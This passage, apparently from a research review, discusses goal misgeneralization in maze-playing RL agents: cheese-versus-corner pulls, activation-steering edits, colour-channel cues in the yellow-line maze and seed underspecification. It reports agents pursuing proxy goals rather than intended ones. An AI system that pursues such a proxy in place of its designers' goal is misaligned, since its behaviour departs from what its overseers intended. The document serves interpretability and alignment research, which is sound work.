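The argument also has a gap. "Go to the corner" does not maximize reward in 5 × 5 training, but many policies besides "always go to the cheese" do. In the large training mazes, a mouse could collect every piece by heading for the upper right and switching to the cheese once both were close. It would differ from a general cheese-seeker only when the cheese lay far from the corner, which never happened in those mazes. The agent found the cheese in nearly every training episode, so its failures elsewhere don't show that it learned a policy that earned less than full reward in training. They are compatible with two policies earning the same training reward,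 one of which is a mixture that is hard to describe as a single goal.

Turner's argument is stronger against the assumption that an agent must have learned one of a few neat candidate goals, such as "corner" or "cheese". The 5 × 5 agent learned neither. Grietzer and Turner acknowledged that a single goal might still explain much of its behaviour. Under that goal, the agent would gain a little value on each step for being near the top right and a fixed amount for reaching the cheese. It would also have to discount the future and not know that taking the cheese ended the game. They doubted that this account would predict the agent's choices in detail, but thought it deserved a fair test.

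A reader of their post thought the result might reflect the agent's weakness more than how goals form. The reader expected DreamerV3, a stronger learning method that learns a model of its environment, to get the cheese more often than the 5 × 5 agent did, and offered an even bet that it would get the cheese more than 90% of the time. Turner replied that the agent was hardly weak, since it mastered its training mazes, as did a version with a quarter as many channels per layer. Ulisse Mini had also trained new networks of the same design and found similar behaviour. Turner expected DreamerV3 to miss some cheese too, and would have been somewhat surprised by a rate above 90%.

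The two came closer to agreement about the training mazes. The reader proposed letting the cheese appear only on 25 squares scattered across the maze. The cheese would have as many possible positions as in a 5 × 5 region, but no single direction would lead to all of them. Turner thought an agent trained this way had a good chance of coming closer to seeking cheese everywhere. If so, the number of possible positions would matter less than whether they are all in the same part of the maze.

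## Inside one maze network: cheese tracking alongside a pull to the corner

The agent trained with cheese in a 5 × 5 region sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and the layout of the maze partly predicts which. Its behaviour alone doesn't show whether the network holds two separate tendencies or one complicated rule, so Mini and colleagues changed some of the numbers the network computes internally and recorded how the agent's moves changed. They identified the parts of the network that track the cheese. They also found a way to cancel most of the cheese's effect, after which the agent mostly headed for the top-right region.

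### Channels and activations

Training sets the network's 3.5 million parameters, which then stay fixed. At each step, the network passes an image of the maze through 15 convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, showing how strongly its pattern appears at each place. These numbers, called activations, change with every image.

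Mini and colleagues studied a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, for 32,768 activations in all. Each channel keeps the rough layout of the maze, so a number in the upper left of the grid depends mostly on the upper left of the image. The researchers moved the cheese around and inspected each channel by eye. In eleven channels, the pattern of activations moved with the cheese. Channel 55, for example, had positive values where the cheese was and mostly negative values elsewhere. When the researchers set all of channel 55 to zero, the mouse became slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese, and they saw no other change in its behaviour.

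### Copying activations between mazes

A channel that tracks the cheese might also carry other information, such as where the walls are. To check, Mini and colleagues recorded the activations of the eleven channels in one maze, then ran the network on another maze and substituted the recorded activations before the remaining layers ran. If the channels affect behaviour only through the cheese's location, copying activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should make no difference, even though the walls are different. Copying them from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved.

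The team tried this in 200 mazes. The mouse's most probable move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the activations came from a maze with cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The 40% probably understates how much the cheese's location matters, because the best branch is often the same for both locations. The channels also seem to carry a little information about something else, since the move sometimes changed even when the cheese was in the same place.

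In the team's examples, the mouse went to the copied location if it was near the top-right corner and ignored it if it was far from that corner. The mouse treats real cheese in much the same way.

The difference was smaller when the team averaged the change in the mouse's move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. The average change was 1.26% when the copied activations came from a maze with cheese at a random location and 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For eleven other randomly chosen channels, the averages were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues had expected a clearer result if the original eleven channels carried only the cheese's location. But most squares in a maze are in corridors, where the cheese's location often makes little difference to the best move, so an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few forks.

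### Steering the mouse with one number

Mini and colleagues next set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at a position they chose. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, although they had left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. They had tuned the edit's strength by hand on one maze, and the edit did not work for every target.

They measured how well it worked by calculating the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the shortest path from the start to a target square. If a target is two moves away and the moves have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Using the mean keeps long paths from scoring lower just because they have more moves.

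In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average score over all possible targets was 0.647 when the team edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These scores are not success rates. If every move on a ten-move path had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would follow the path exactly less than 3% of the time, though it might still arrive after detours.

Putting real cheese at the target attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit. Mini and colleagues took this to mean that the network has cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not found. Another possible reason is that changing one number per channel is a poor imitation of real cheese.

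Both the edits and real cheese worked less well for targets far from the route between the start and the top-right corner. To reach such a target, the mouse has to leave the route at a fork and keep moving away from it, and the unedited network gives those moves a low probability. The edits raised the scores of both near and far targets, but far targets started lower. The team had removed the cheese for this test, so the mouse's preference for the route to the corner cannot have come from cheese in the maze.

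### Subtracting the cheese

The team also found a way to cancel most of the cheese's influence. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a "cheese vector". They then subtracted this vector from the activations at later steps. Suppose the layer had only two activations instead of 32,768, and they were (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without. The cheese vector would be (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1), and subtracting it from later activations of (4, 6) would give (3, 5).

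At the starting square, this subtraction restores the activations of a maze without cheese. The team calculated the vector only once, at that square, but also subtracted it at every later step, where the result might not match a maze without cheese. In 100 mazes, the subtraction still made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, and the mouse mostly headed for the top-right region instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made its moves somewhat incoherent, so subtracting the cheese vector did more than disrupt the network.

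Peli Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location from the network. This would explain why a vector from one maze works in another if the cheese is within about two squares of the same place. It would also explain why adding the vector doesn't make the mouse seek cheese more, since the network has already detected the cheese. In some mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. In a few others, the two changes led to different behavior, so hiding the cheese is only an approximate description.

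Turner made a similar vector for the corner by opening a path to the extreme top right of a maze and subtracting the original maze's activations from those of the edited one. Adding this vector drew the mouse more strongly to the corner, often in other mazes too. When Turner added it while subtracting the cheese vector, both effects appeared. Subtracting the cheese vector removed most of the attraction to cheese, but subtracting the corner vector on its own had almost no effect on the pull to the corner.

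*Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) reports further signs of this pull in a maze network from the same family. In one maze without cheese, the mouse moved up, towards the top-right corner, with a probability of over 80%. Trim and Grayston also made saliency maps, which serve the same purpose as the attribution maps used in CoinRun. When the cheese was in the bottom left, the map highlighted a broad area in the top right strongly and the cheese only faintly. These are single examples, but they agree with Mini and colleagues' results.

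### Direction channels near the output

Follow-up work on Mini and colleagues' network examined the last convolutional layer, where some channels make the mouse likely to move in a particular direction. High total activation in channel 121 makes it likely to go up, and high total activation in channel 73 makes it likely to go right. In large mazes with cheese in the usual 5 × 5 region, a high total in channel 121 at the decision square almost always meant the cheese was up. With cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time when the total was high, but usually moved away from the cheese by doing so. When channel 73's total was high in mazes with cheese elsewhere, the corner was to the right in about two-thirds of cases and the cheese was to the right in one-third.

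The layers after the direction channels thus respond the same way whether a direction leads to the cheese or to the corner. The misgeneralization therefore starts in those channels or earlier, but this doesn't explain why the channels activate for the corner.

In a test of 1,000 mazes, each with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, setting channel 121 to zero raised the mouse's success rate at finding the cheese from 40% to 52%. This confirms that the channel pushes the mouse up. It is weaker evidence about goals, because removing any upward push is likely to help when the cheese is at the bottom.

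A network trained on the box-pushing game Sokoban has somewhat similar channels. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that it stores planned moves in channels that each represent one direction. A high activation at a location means a box there will move in that direction.

### Locating the cheese and seeking it

A commenter on Mini and colleagues' forum post asked why they described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief whether or not the mouse wants to reach it.

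The team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" meant any part of the network that draws the mouse to a location that tracks the cheese. They argued that any motivation must consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation on their own. They also thought that different channels started slightly different cheese-seeking computations. Editing channel 88 had almost the same effect as editing channel 55, but the effect of channel 42 seemed limited to certain parts of the maze.

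The experiments fit the commenter's description of the channels quite well. Changing the channels changes where the mouse goes, while adding the cheese vector doesn't make it seek cheese more. But if the network stored the cheese's location without using it, changing the channels would not affect the mouse's moves. Some later part of the network must turn that location into movement towards the cheese, so the agent relies on the cheese as a cue, wherever in the network its "wish" to reach it lies.

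*High-level interpretability* (2023) compared which information different networks keep, using probes, simple models that predict an object's location from a layer's activations. The probes located cheese better in the middle and later layers of a cheese-seeking network than in those of a corner-seeking network or an untrained one. They located a red gem, which was irrelevant to the cheese-seeking network, about as well in that network as in the untrained one. This suggests that networks keep the information they use to choose moves, but the method cannot distinguish a goal from other useful information.

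In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse that wants cheese with olives, but not cheese alone, counts as wanting cheese. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The 5 × 5 agent illustrates the difficulty, because one could describe it as having two goals or one complicated goal. Each edit has the same effect on the mouse's moves under either description.

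### Other agents with several targets

Other agents also seem to follow more than one goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, often with no explanation for which one they chose.

Not every network has separate channels for each target. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studied an agent in Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. In a test maze without locks, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it still took the blue key first 93% of the time. The network used the same channels for all the targets, with a different level of activation for each. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent take the green key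 first 94% of the time.

An edit like this may redirect an agent through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. The same concern applies to setting one number in channel 55 to +5.5. It applies less to Mini and colleagues' copying test, which used activations from real mazes, though combining them with another maze's activations was still artificial.

In a more complex game called Craftax, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* found no explicit representation of goals in an agent's activations. Probes on the activations did no better than probes on the raw observations. But replacing between 500 and 50,000 of the agent's roughly 5 million parameters with those from versions retrained on other tasks made it do as well on those tasks as the retrained versions. The paper interpreted these parameters as goal-specific reflexes.

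### Exposing a cue that was already there

Subtracting the cheese vector didn't change the maze network's parameters, so it cannot have taught the mouse to go to the corner. The pull to the corner was already there, and the cheese had often outweighed it. Weakening one cue can therefore expose another that the agent had already learned, without any proxy substitution.

In this case, though, the experimenters weakened the network's pull to the cheese, the intended cue, and exposed its pull to the corner, the proxy. A designer who randomizes the cheese's position hopes to weaken the pull to the corner and leave the network following the cheese, but subtracting Turner's corner vector did not achieve this.

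Turner also tried the cheese vector on the networks trained with other regions. It had no effect on the one trained with cheese only in the corner square, which ignored the cheese anyway. It worked on the others, although the result for the 2 × 2 region was ambiguous. This suggests that varying the cheese's position created the attraction to cheese rather than exposing one that already existed. The evidence is limited because there was only one network for each region and Turner judged the effects from plots of individual mazes.

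The claim that randomization could expose an existing cue is an inference from edits to a trained network. Retraining changes the network's parameters, so it could also strengthen or weaken the second cue. An experimenter could test this by continuing to train the 5 × 5 network with cheese anywhere in the maze and repeating the copying test at intervals. If the pull to the corner faded while the cheese channels affected the network's output as much as before, retraining would have exposed an existing attraction to cheese. If the channels' influence grew, the network would have come to rely more on the cheese.

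## The yellow line: colour or shape once position is random

In the cheese mazes, the mouse could learn to follow the cheese's position or its appearance. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze where the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so colour and shape predicted reward but position did not. When one object had the line's colour and another had its shape, the agent usually went to the one with the matching colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, later trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze and tested them on more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents had learned to find the line through particular colour channels of the image, and that retraining could change which object an agent preferred.

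### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse much as they had in the cheese mazes, with a yellow line in place of the cheese. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, both in random places. The gem matched the training goal in colour, and the red line matched it in shape. The mouse occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). This figure excludes cases where the mouse had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

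The exclusion makes sense, because when the line is on the only route to the gem, the mouse must touch it whichever object it is heading for. The stated exclusion does not cover the reverse case, where the gem is on the only route to the red line and the mouse reaches the gem first either way. If such cases made up a fifth of the trials, the mouse would still have chosen the gem in about 86% of the rest, so they probably matter little.

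Langosco and colleagues called this kind of failure "observation ambiguity", meaning that several visible features identify the goal in training but no longer occur together at test. The yellow line is a clear case of residual ambiguity, since every goal in training was both yellow and a line.

Langosco and colleagues did not train a matched agent with the yellow line in a fixed place, so we cannot tell whether the agent switched to colour because position had stopped working. Randomizing position could have increased, decreased or not changed the agent's reliance on colour.

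An agent trained with a fixed line would probably run to the line's usual place and ignore both objects. An experimenter would therefore have to compare the two agents' move probabilities, not just count which object each reached first.

### Objects missing from the image

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first repeated the experiment with the original code and settings, and found a flaw in the images. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a maze of 25 × 25 squares, each square is then two or three pixels wide, and a thin diagonal line can vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was completely invisible in about half, but the gem in only about 20%. When visible, each object was only one to four coloured pixels. The gem and the training line were also slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line had a few yellow pixels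 on it.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek considered the original result relatively weak because the agent often could not see the red line. As a rough estimate, if the two objects vanish independently, the agent would see both in 40% of mazes, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. An agent with no preference would go to the visible object when it saw only one, and would reach the gem first half the time when it saw both or neither. It would therefore reach the gem first in 40 + 20 + 5 = 65% of mazes. The flaw could give the gem a large advantage, but 65% is still well short of 89%.

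The flaw also affected training. If the line was often invisible, the agent had to find it some other way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggested that it might have learned to follow a search routine, such as keeping to the left wall, as well as to head for a line it could see.

### A simpler maze

To remove these problems, Ramanauskas and Şimşek drew new lines and gems in pure colours and used only 5 × 5 mazes, in which every object stayed visible at the lower resolution. They also removed dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other, and ended each test episode when the agent touched either object. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. The first agent they trained on a yellow line also preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so the original result did not depend on the missing lines.

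They then trained 100 agents in the same way, changing only the random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices. The seed determined each network's starting weights and its training levels. Each agent trained for 10 million steps and was then tested on the same 1,000 new levels.

An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. To measure how often, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. They therefore treated reaching an object first in 80% of levels as a full preference for it. On this scale, 50% means no preference, and 20% means a full preference for the other object.

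They also recorded how long each episode lasted, to distinguish agents with a different goal from agents that had lost their skill. A trained agent took four steps on average to reach a goal, and an agent moving at random took 96. The average can be misleading because an agent that solves most levels quickly but gets stuck in the rest can average more steps than a random one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this was rare.

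### Yellow as red plus green

Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, while several had no preference but were just as competent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one. Many of the same agents now preferred the line, although others still preferred the gem. This is odd if the agents were only looking for yellow things, because a green line is no more yellow than a red one. When the line was blue, some agents became less competent.

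The explanation begins with how the agent receives colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, which record the amounts of red, green and blue at each point on a scale from 0 to 255. Pure yellow has no channel of its own. It is 255 in the red channel, 255 in the green channel and 0 in the blue channel. On a black background, where every channel is 0, the objects look like this:

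| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |
| Blue line | Nothing | Nothing | Line |

In training, the line appears in the same place in the red and green channels, so an agent can find it through either channel. Suppose an agent learns to use only the green channel. In a maze with a yellow gem and a red line, the gem is the only object it can see. It goes to the gem, and an observer concludes that it prefers colour to shape.

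Now suppose the same agent has to choose between a yellow gem and a green line. Both are equally bright in the green channel, where the green line looks exactly as the yellow line did in training, while the gem has a different outline. The agent goes to the line. It is using the same channel as in the other test, but an observer concludes that it prefers shape to colour.

An agent that uses only the red channel would do the opposite, choosing a red line over the gem and the gem over a green line. Shape still plays some role here, because the agent needs to tell a line from a gem when both are visible. But the channel it uses determines which objects it can compare.

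This explanation did not at first fit the original test. Any agents that used the red channel should have preferred the red line to the gem, but few did. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the textured backgrounds were the reason. The backgrounds contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, which could make a line easier to see in one channel than in another.

### Black backgrounds

To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on a yellow line against pure black. The results with the red line and the green line were now much more alike, which suggests that the textures had caused much of the difference. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, as expected if they had learned to use both channels. One remaining difference was that agents that preferred the red line became somewhat less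 competent in this test, while those that preferred the green line did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek thought the colours of the walls or the mouse might be responsible.

The channel explanation also predicts that an individual agent using the green channel will prefer a green line to a red line in one test and a yellow gem to a red line in another, because the red line is invisible to it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used linear regression to predict the second preference from the first across the 100 agents. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). The researchers called the relationship reasonably strong but weaker than they had expected.

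Chance in the tests cannot explain much of the remaining 44%, because with 1,000 levels each agent's measured preference is accurate to within about three percentage points. Some of it may arise because a straight line fits badly when many agents are close to the limits of 20% and 80%. But some agents clearly did not behave as the explanation predicts. One, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek called Agent-8894 after its random seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. They suggested that it had learned both colour and shape, with a preference for green but a stronger one for lines.

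In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background. They expected no goal misgeneralization, because a red line appears only in the red channel and the agents therefore had no choice of channel. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. The yellow line looks exactly like the training goal in the red channel, so an agent using that channel alone should have chosen the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain the result and left it for future research.

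Some agents may also have used the green channel, but treated green as a sign that an object was not the goal. A yellow line would then attract them through the red channel and repel them through the green one. Another test of the red-line agents gives a hint of this. When they had to choose between a red line and a green or blue one, some reached the red line first in more than 80% of levels. Since an agent that ignored the other line would step on it about 20% of the time, these agents seem to have avoided it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggested that they might have taken green and blue lines for walls.

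All of this evidence comes from the agents' choices. Changing one channel of an image at a time and measuring the effect on the move probabilities could show whether an agent that seemed to use only the green channel actually ignored the others. It could also show whether green sometimes made the agent less likely to choose an object.

### Randomizing a colour that people can name

For some agents, the cue that remained after position was randomized was closer to "a line in the green channel", which is neither the colour yellow nor the line shape alone. "Colour or shape" seemed to cover the possibilities because people see a yellow line as having one colour and one shape, but the network's input is not described in those terms.

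This matters for anyone who tries to remove colour as a cue by randomizing it, as with position. Suppose a designer randomizes the line's colour among yellow, green, cyan and white. No single colour would then predict reward, but all four have a value of 255 in the green channel. An agent that looks only at that channel would find every line as easily as before, and would still miss a red line completely. To make the green channel unreliable as a cue, the designer would also have to include lines with no green in them, such as red, blue and purple ones.

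Other networks have relied on cues that researchers had not set out to study. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained classifiers on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity predicted the correct label equally well. The classifiers did very well on new photographs of the same kind, but none of the three cues was enough to explain their accuracy. Scimeca and colleagues concluded that there was probably a fourth cue that nobody had labelled.

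A cue can even have no visible effect on training performance. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformer language networks to judge strings of brackets. A network could get every training example right by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal or that the brackets were properly nested. Strings such as ")(" separate these rules, because the numbers are equal but the nesting is wrong. Most networks followed one of the two rules on such strings, but a small group followed a third, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. These networks could not have been using this rule in training, where it gets half of the incorrect strings wrong. The researchers suggested that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only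 on familiar kinds of strings.

A designer who lists the possible cues and tests each pair could therefore still miss the one that the agent follows. Varying features that seem irrelevant can expose a cue that nobody listed. In the maze, changing the line from red to green changed the result, although neither colour had been a goal in training.

### White lines and rare agents

Some of the 200 yellow-line agents behaved very differently from the rest, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents, identical except for the random seed, to look for unusual cases. They used a white line on a black background. White is 255 in all three colour channels, which gives an agent more ways to find the line. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair.

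One pair was a white gem and a yellow line. The gem had exactly the right colour, while the line had the right shape but was missing from the blue channel. If agents generally preferred colour to shape, most should have chosen the gem, but only one of the 512, Agent-439, strongly preferred it while remaining highly competent. This is further evidence that the original 89% did not reflect a general preference for colour. Brown and Young, who used a different network, also found no such preference in their maze agents, for which shape usually mattered more than colour.

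Other agents were unusual in different ways. Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when both lines were a single pure colour (red, green or blue), but it strongly preferred purple lines. Two agents did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Agent-2505 had no colour preference and did well in every test. One agent seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but these preferences were so slight that Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed them to chance.

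The researchers searched for outliers by sorting the results in many ways and applying several detection methods. With 22 measurements for each of 512 agents, such a search is bound to turn up something unusual. But Agent-439's preference was strong across 1,000 levels, so it is not a fluke of testing. It is uncertain how common such agents are, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000.

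Most experiments with game agents use far fewer seeds. If one agent in 500 has a particular unusual goal, an experiment with ten agents has only a 2% chance of including such an agent. If all ten agents behave alike, that is good evidence of what usually happens, but weak evidence that a particular retrained agent will do the same.

### Underspecification

Training that leaves the choice of cue open is an example of underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. These models may still behave differently on other data. Testing the agents on more mazes with yellow lines would therefore not show which colour channel they use, because an agent that uses the red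 channel and one that uses the green channel would both succeed.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between doing well in training and behaving as intended. As an example of such a conflict, they describe a skin lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had made around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so the most accurate classifier for those photographs would use it, and retraining with another seed would probably not help. In an underspecified case, some solutions avoid the unwanted cue and do just as well in training, but nothing in the training data favours them. Retraining can then produce a model with a different flaw or none.

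D'Amour and colleagues therefore retrained models with different seeds and compared them on tests designed to reveal differences. They found underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. The yellow-line agents were similar in that they became equally good at the same training task but differed in whether they went to a green line or a yellow gem.

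Seeds do not always matter this much. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) compared 15 image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights and were almost equally accurate. The paper tested whether each classifier matched an object to one with the same shape or one with the same colour. On average, the classifiers chose the shape match 63% of the time, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. The seed changed how strongly a classifier favoured shape, but all 15 favoured it by the end of training.

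Scimeca and colleagues found even more agreement between networks. They trained classifiers on images of simple objects whose colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label equally well. Three types of network, each trained with ten sets of starting weights, all favoured colour. To estimate how simple each cue was, Scimeca and colleagues found the smallest network that could learn it. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters and shape about 17,600, so the networks favoured the cue that was easiest to represent.

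These results are compatible with the maze experiments. If one cue is much simpler than the others, most networks may learn it regardless of their seed. But a line in the red channel is as simple as the same line in the green channel, and on a black background little else distinguishes the two, so small differences in the starting weights could determine which one an agent uses. If this is right, seeds should matter most when randomization leaves several cues that are about equally easy to learn.

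So although disagreement between seeds is a sign of underspecification, agreement does not show that training has identified the intended goal. The networks may agree only because they share an inductive bias.

Averages can also hide disagreement between seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested small language models trained with 80 seeds on sentences that fitted two grammatical rules. On test sentences that separated the rules, a model would score 100% if it followed the correct rule and 0% if it followed the other. With some mixtures of training data, the scores clustered near these two extremes, so an average of 50% would describe almost none of the models. *Position* (2026) points out that researchers who study a behaviour across seeds implicitly treat the details of each seed as noise. In the yellow-line maze, those details included which object the agent went to.

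### How far the results reach

Ramanauskas and Şimşek were cautious about applying their results elsewhere. They thought the simplified maze might not be varied enough for agents to learn meaningful general rules, and they expected more complex agents to show a real preference between colour and shape even if these agents did not. They noted that objects in real images rarely have colours confined to one or two channels. An explanation of one trained agent's behaviour might also no longer hold after retraining with a different seed.

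Ramanauskas and Şimşek thought that large AI models might also have rare outliers, but that it would be infeasible to retrain the most advanced ones hundreds of times to look for them. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence from smaller language models. It compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, varying the starting weights and the order of the data. Performance was largely stable. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had sudden jumps in their training error, so they were not hidden failures of the kind that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

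However, models with similar scores often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often models of the same size agreed on individual multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, agreement between the final models was only about 0.5. Small models guess at many questions, which probably explains some of the disagreement. The tests also did not set one cue against another, so they don't show whether language models trained with different seeds would follow different cues.

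## Coloured shapes in sequence: how learned values compete

The yellow-line experiments left open whether randomizing one cue makes agents rely more on the others. Brown and Young studied a related question by training agents on one coloured shape and then on another, and they built a simple model of how the agents came to value each colour and shape. Their model predicts that randomizing a cue would strengthen both the intended cue and any remaining proxy, but they did not test this.

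### Training on one or two targets

The agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes in which each square had a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent and its target started on random free squares, so position never predicted reward. Reaching the target earned 1 point and ended the episode, and every other step subtracted 0.1 points. An agent that had not reached the target after 200 steps got nothing more. Each of the 12 possible targets was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring.

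Brown and Young trained one agent on each target for 3 million steps. They copied each agent eight times and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black targets. They left out blue second targets because red and blue each use one colour channel, so the results should be symmetrical. The main analysis covered 108 agents, made up of the 12 originals and the 96 retrained copies. To fit their model, Brown and Young added 190 agents that had trained with or without a second target but always with a distractor, an object that earned nothing, for a total of 298.

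For the tests, Brown and Young added one new colour (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond). This made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They had each agent play 100 episodes with every pair and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

### Consistent choices between unfamiliar objects

Training gave the agents no reason to choose consistently between two unfamiliar objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a separate score for each agent, like a chess rating. If object A scores *d* points more than object B, the agent should choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). This is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A is one point ahead and 88% when it is two points ahead.

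Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.7% of the held-out pairs, not counting near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. A single score per object therefore summarizes an agent's preferences well, and it is reasonable to call that score the object's value to the agent. "Value" here describes the agent's choices and implies nothing about what the agent wants.

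Brown and Young calculated the value of a single feature, such as red, by averaging the scores of all the objects that had it. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

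Values from the first stage persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though neither feature had brought any reward for 3 million steps. Across all two-stage agents without distractors, features that appeared only in the first target had much higher values than in matched agents that had never trained on them.

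When the two targets shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross. Reversing the order of the two targets therefore changed the agents' final preferences. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the targets shared no features.

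The agents' scores during training suggest why. Performance usually dropped when the target changed and then recovered quickly. In some cases it did not drop, because the agent already pursued one of the new target's features. An agent that already goes to red objects will collect a red cross without having learned anything about crosses, so it makes few errors for training to correct.

### Colour and shape in the two maze studies

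In the yellow-line maze, most agents chose a yellow gem over a red line, so colour seemed to matter more than shape. Brown and Young found the opposite on average. The two studies differed in several ways, and neither team trained both kinds of network on the same objects, so any explanation of the conflicting results is conjecture.

One possibility is that shape was easier to see in Brown and Young's mazes. Their objects filled squares of 16 × 16 pixels, while Langosco and colleagues' objects covered one to four pixels, often against a textured background. A network can learn little about the shape of an object that small. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek saw the same preference for the yellow gem in 5 × 5 mazes where the shapes were clearly visible.

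The choice of colours probably mattered more. An agent that looked for the yellow line in the green channel could not detect the red line. But Brown and Young's red and blue targets each used a single channel, so neither had such an advantage. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's white-line agents had almost no colour preference, which also agrees with Brown and Young's result.

The particular shapes may also matter. If Brown and Young had trained only the red-diamond agent, they might have concluded that colour beats shape. A thin diagonal line may be a weak cue for the same unknown reason that a diamond is. The networks also differed. Brown and Young's had three convolutional layers, while the yellow-line agents used a deeper design called IMPALA. Training both designs on yellow lines and on red crosses would show how much of the difference comes from the network and how much from the objects.

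### The latent policy gradient model

Brown and Young's agents had 4.8 million parameters each. Their model, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces these with ten hidden numbers, the same as the total number of colours and shapes. In the simplest form of the model, each number is the value of one feature, and an object's value *v* is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The agent reaches a lone object with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)) and otherwise ends the episode with nothing.

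The model simulates training by repeatedly changing the hidden numbers to make the agent more likely to reach its target. This alone would keep raising the target's value, so the model also includes a bonus, with strength τ, for leaving some randomness in the agent's choices. The two effects balance when the target's value reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's best fit was τ = 0.698, which gives a final value of about 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the target.

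If training continues until this balance, the hidden numbers change from *w* to

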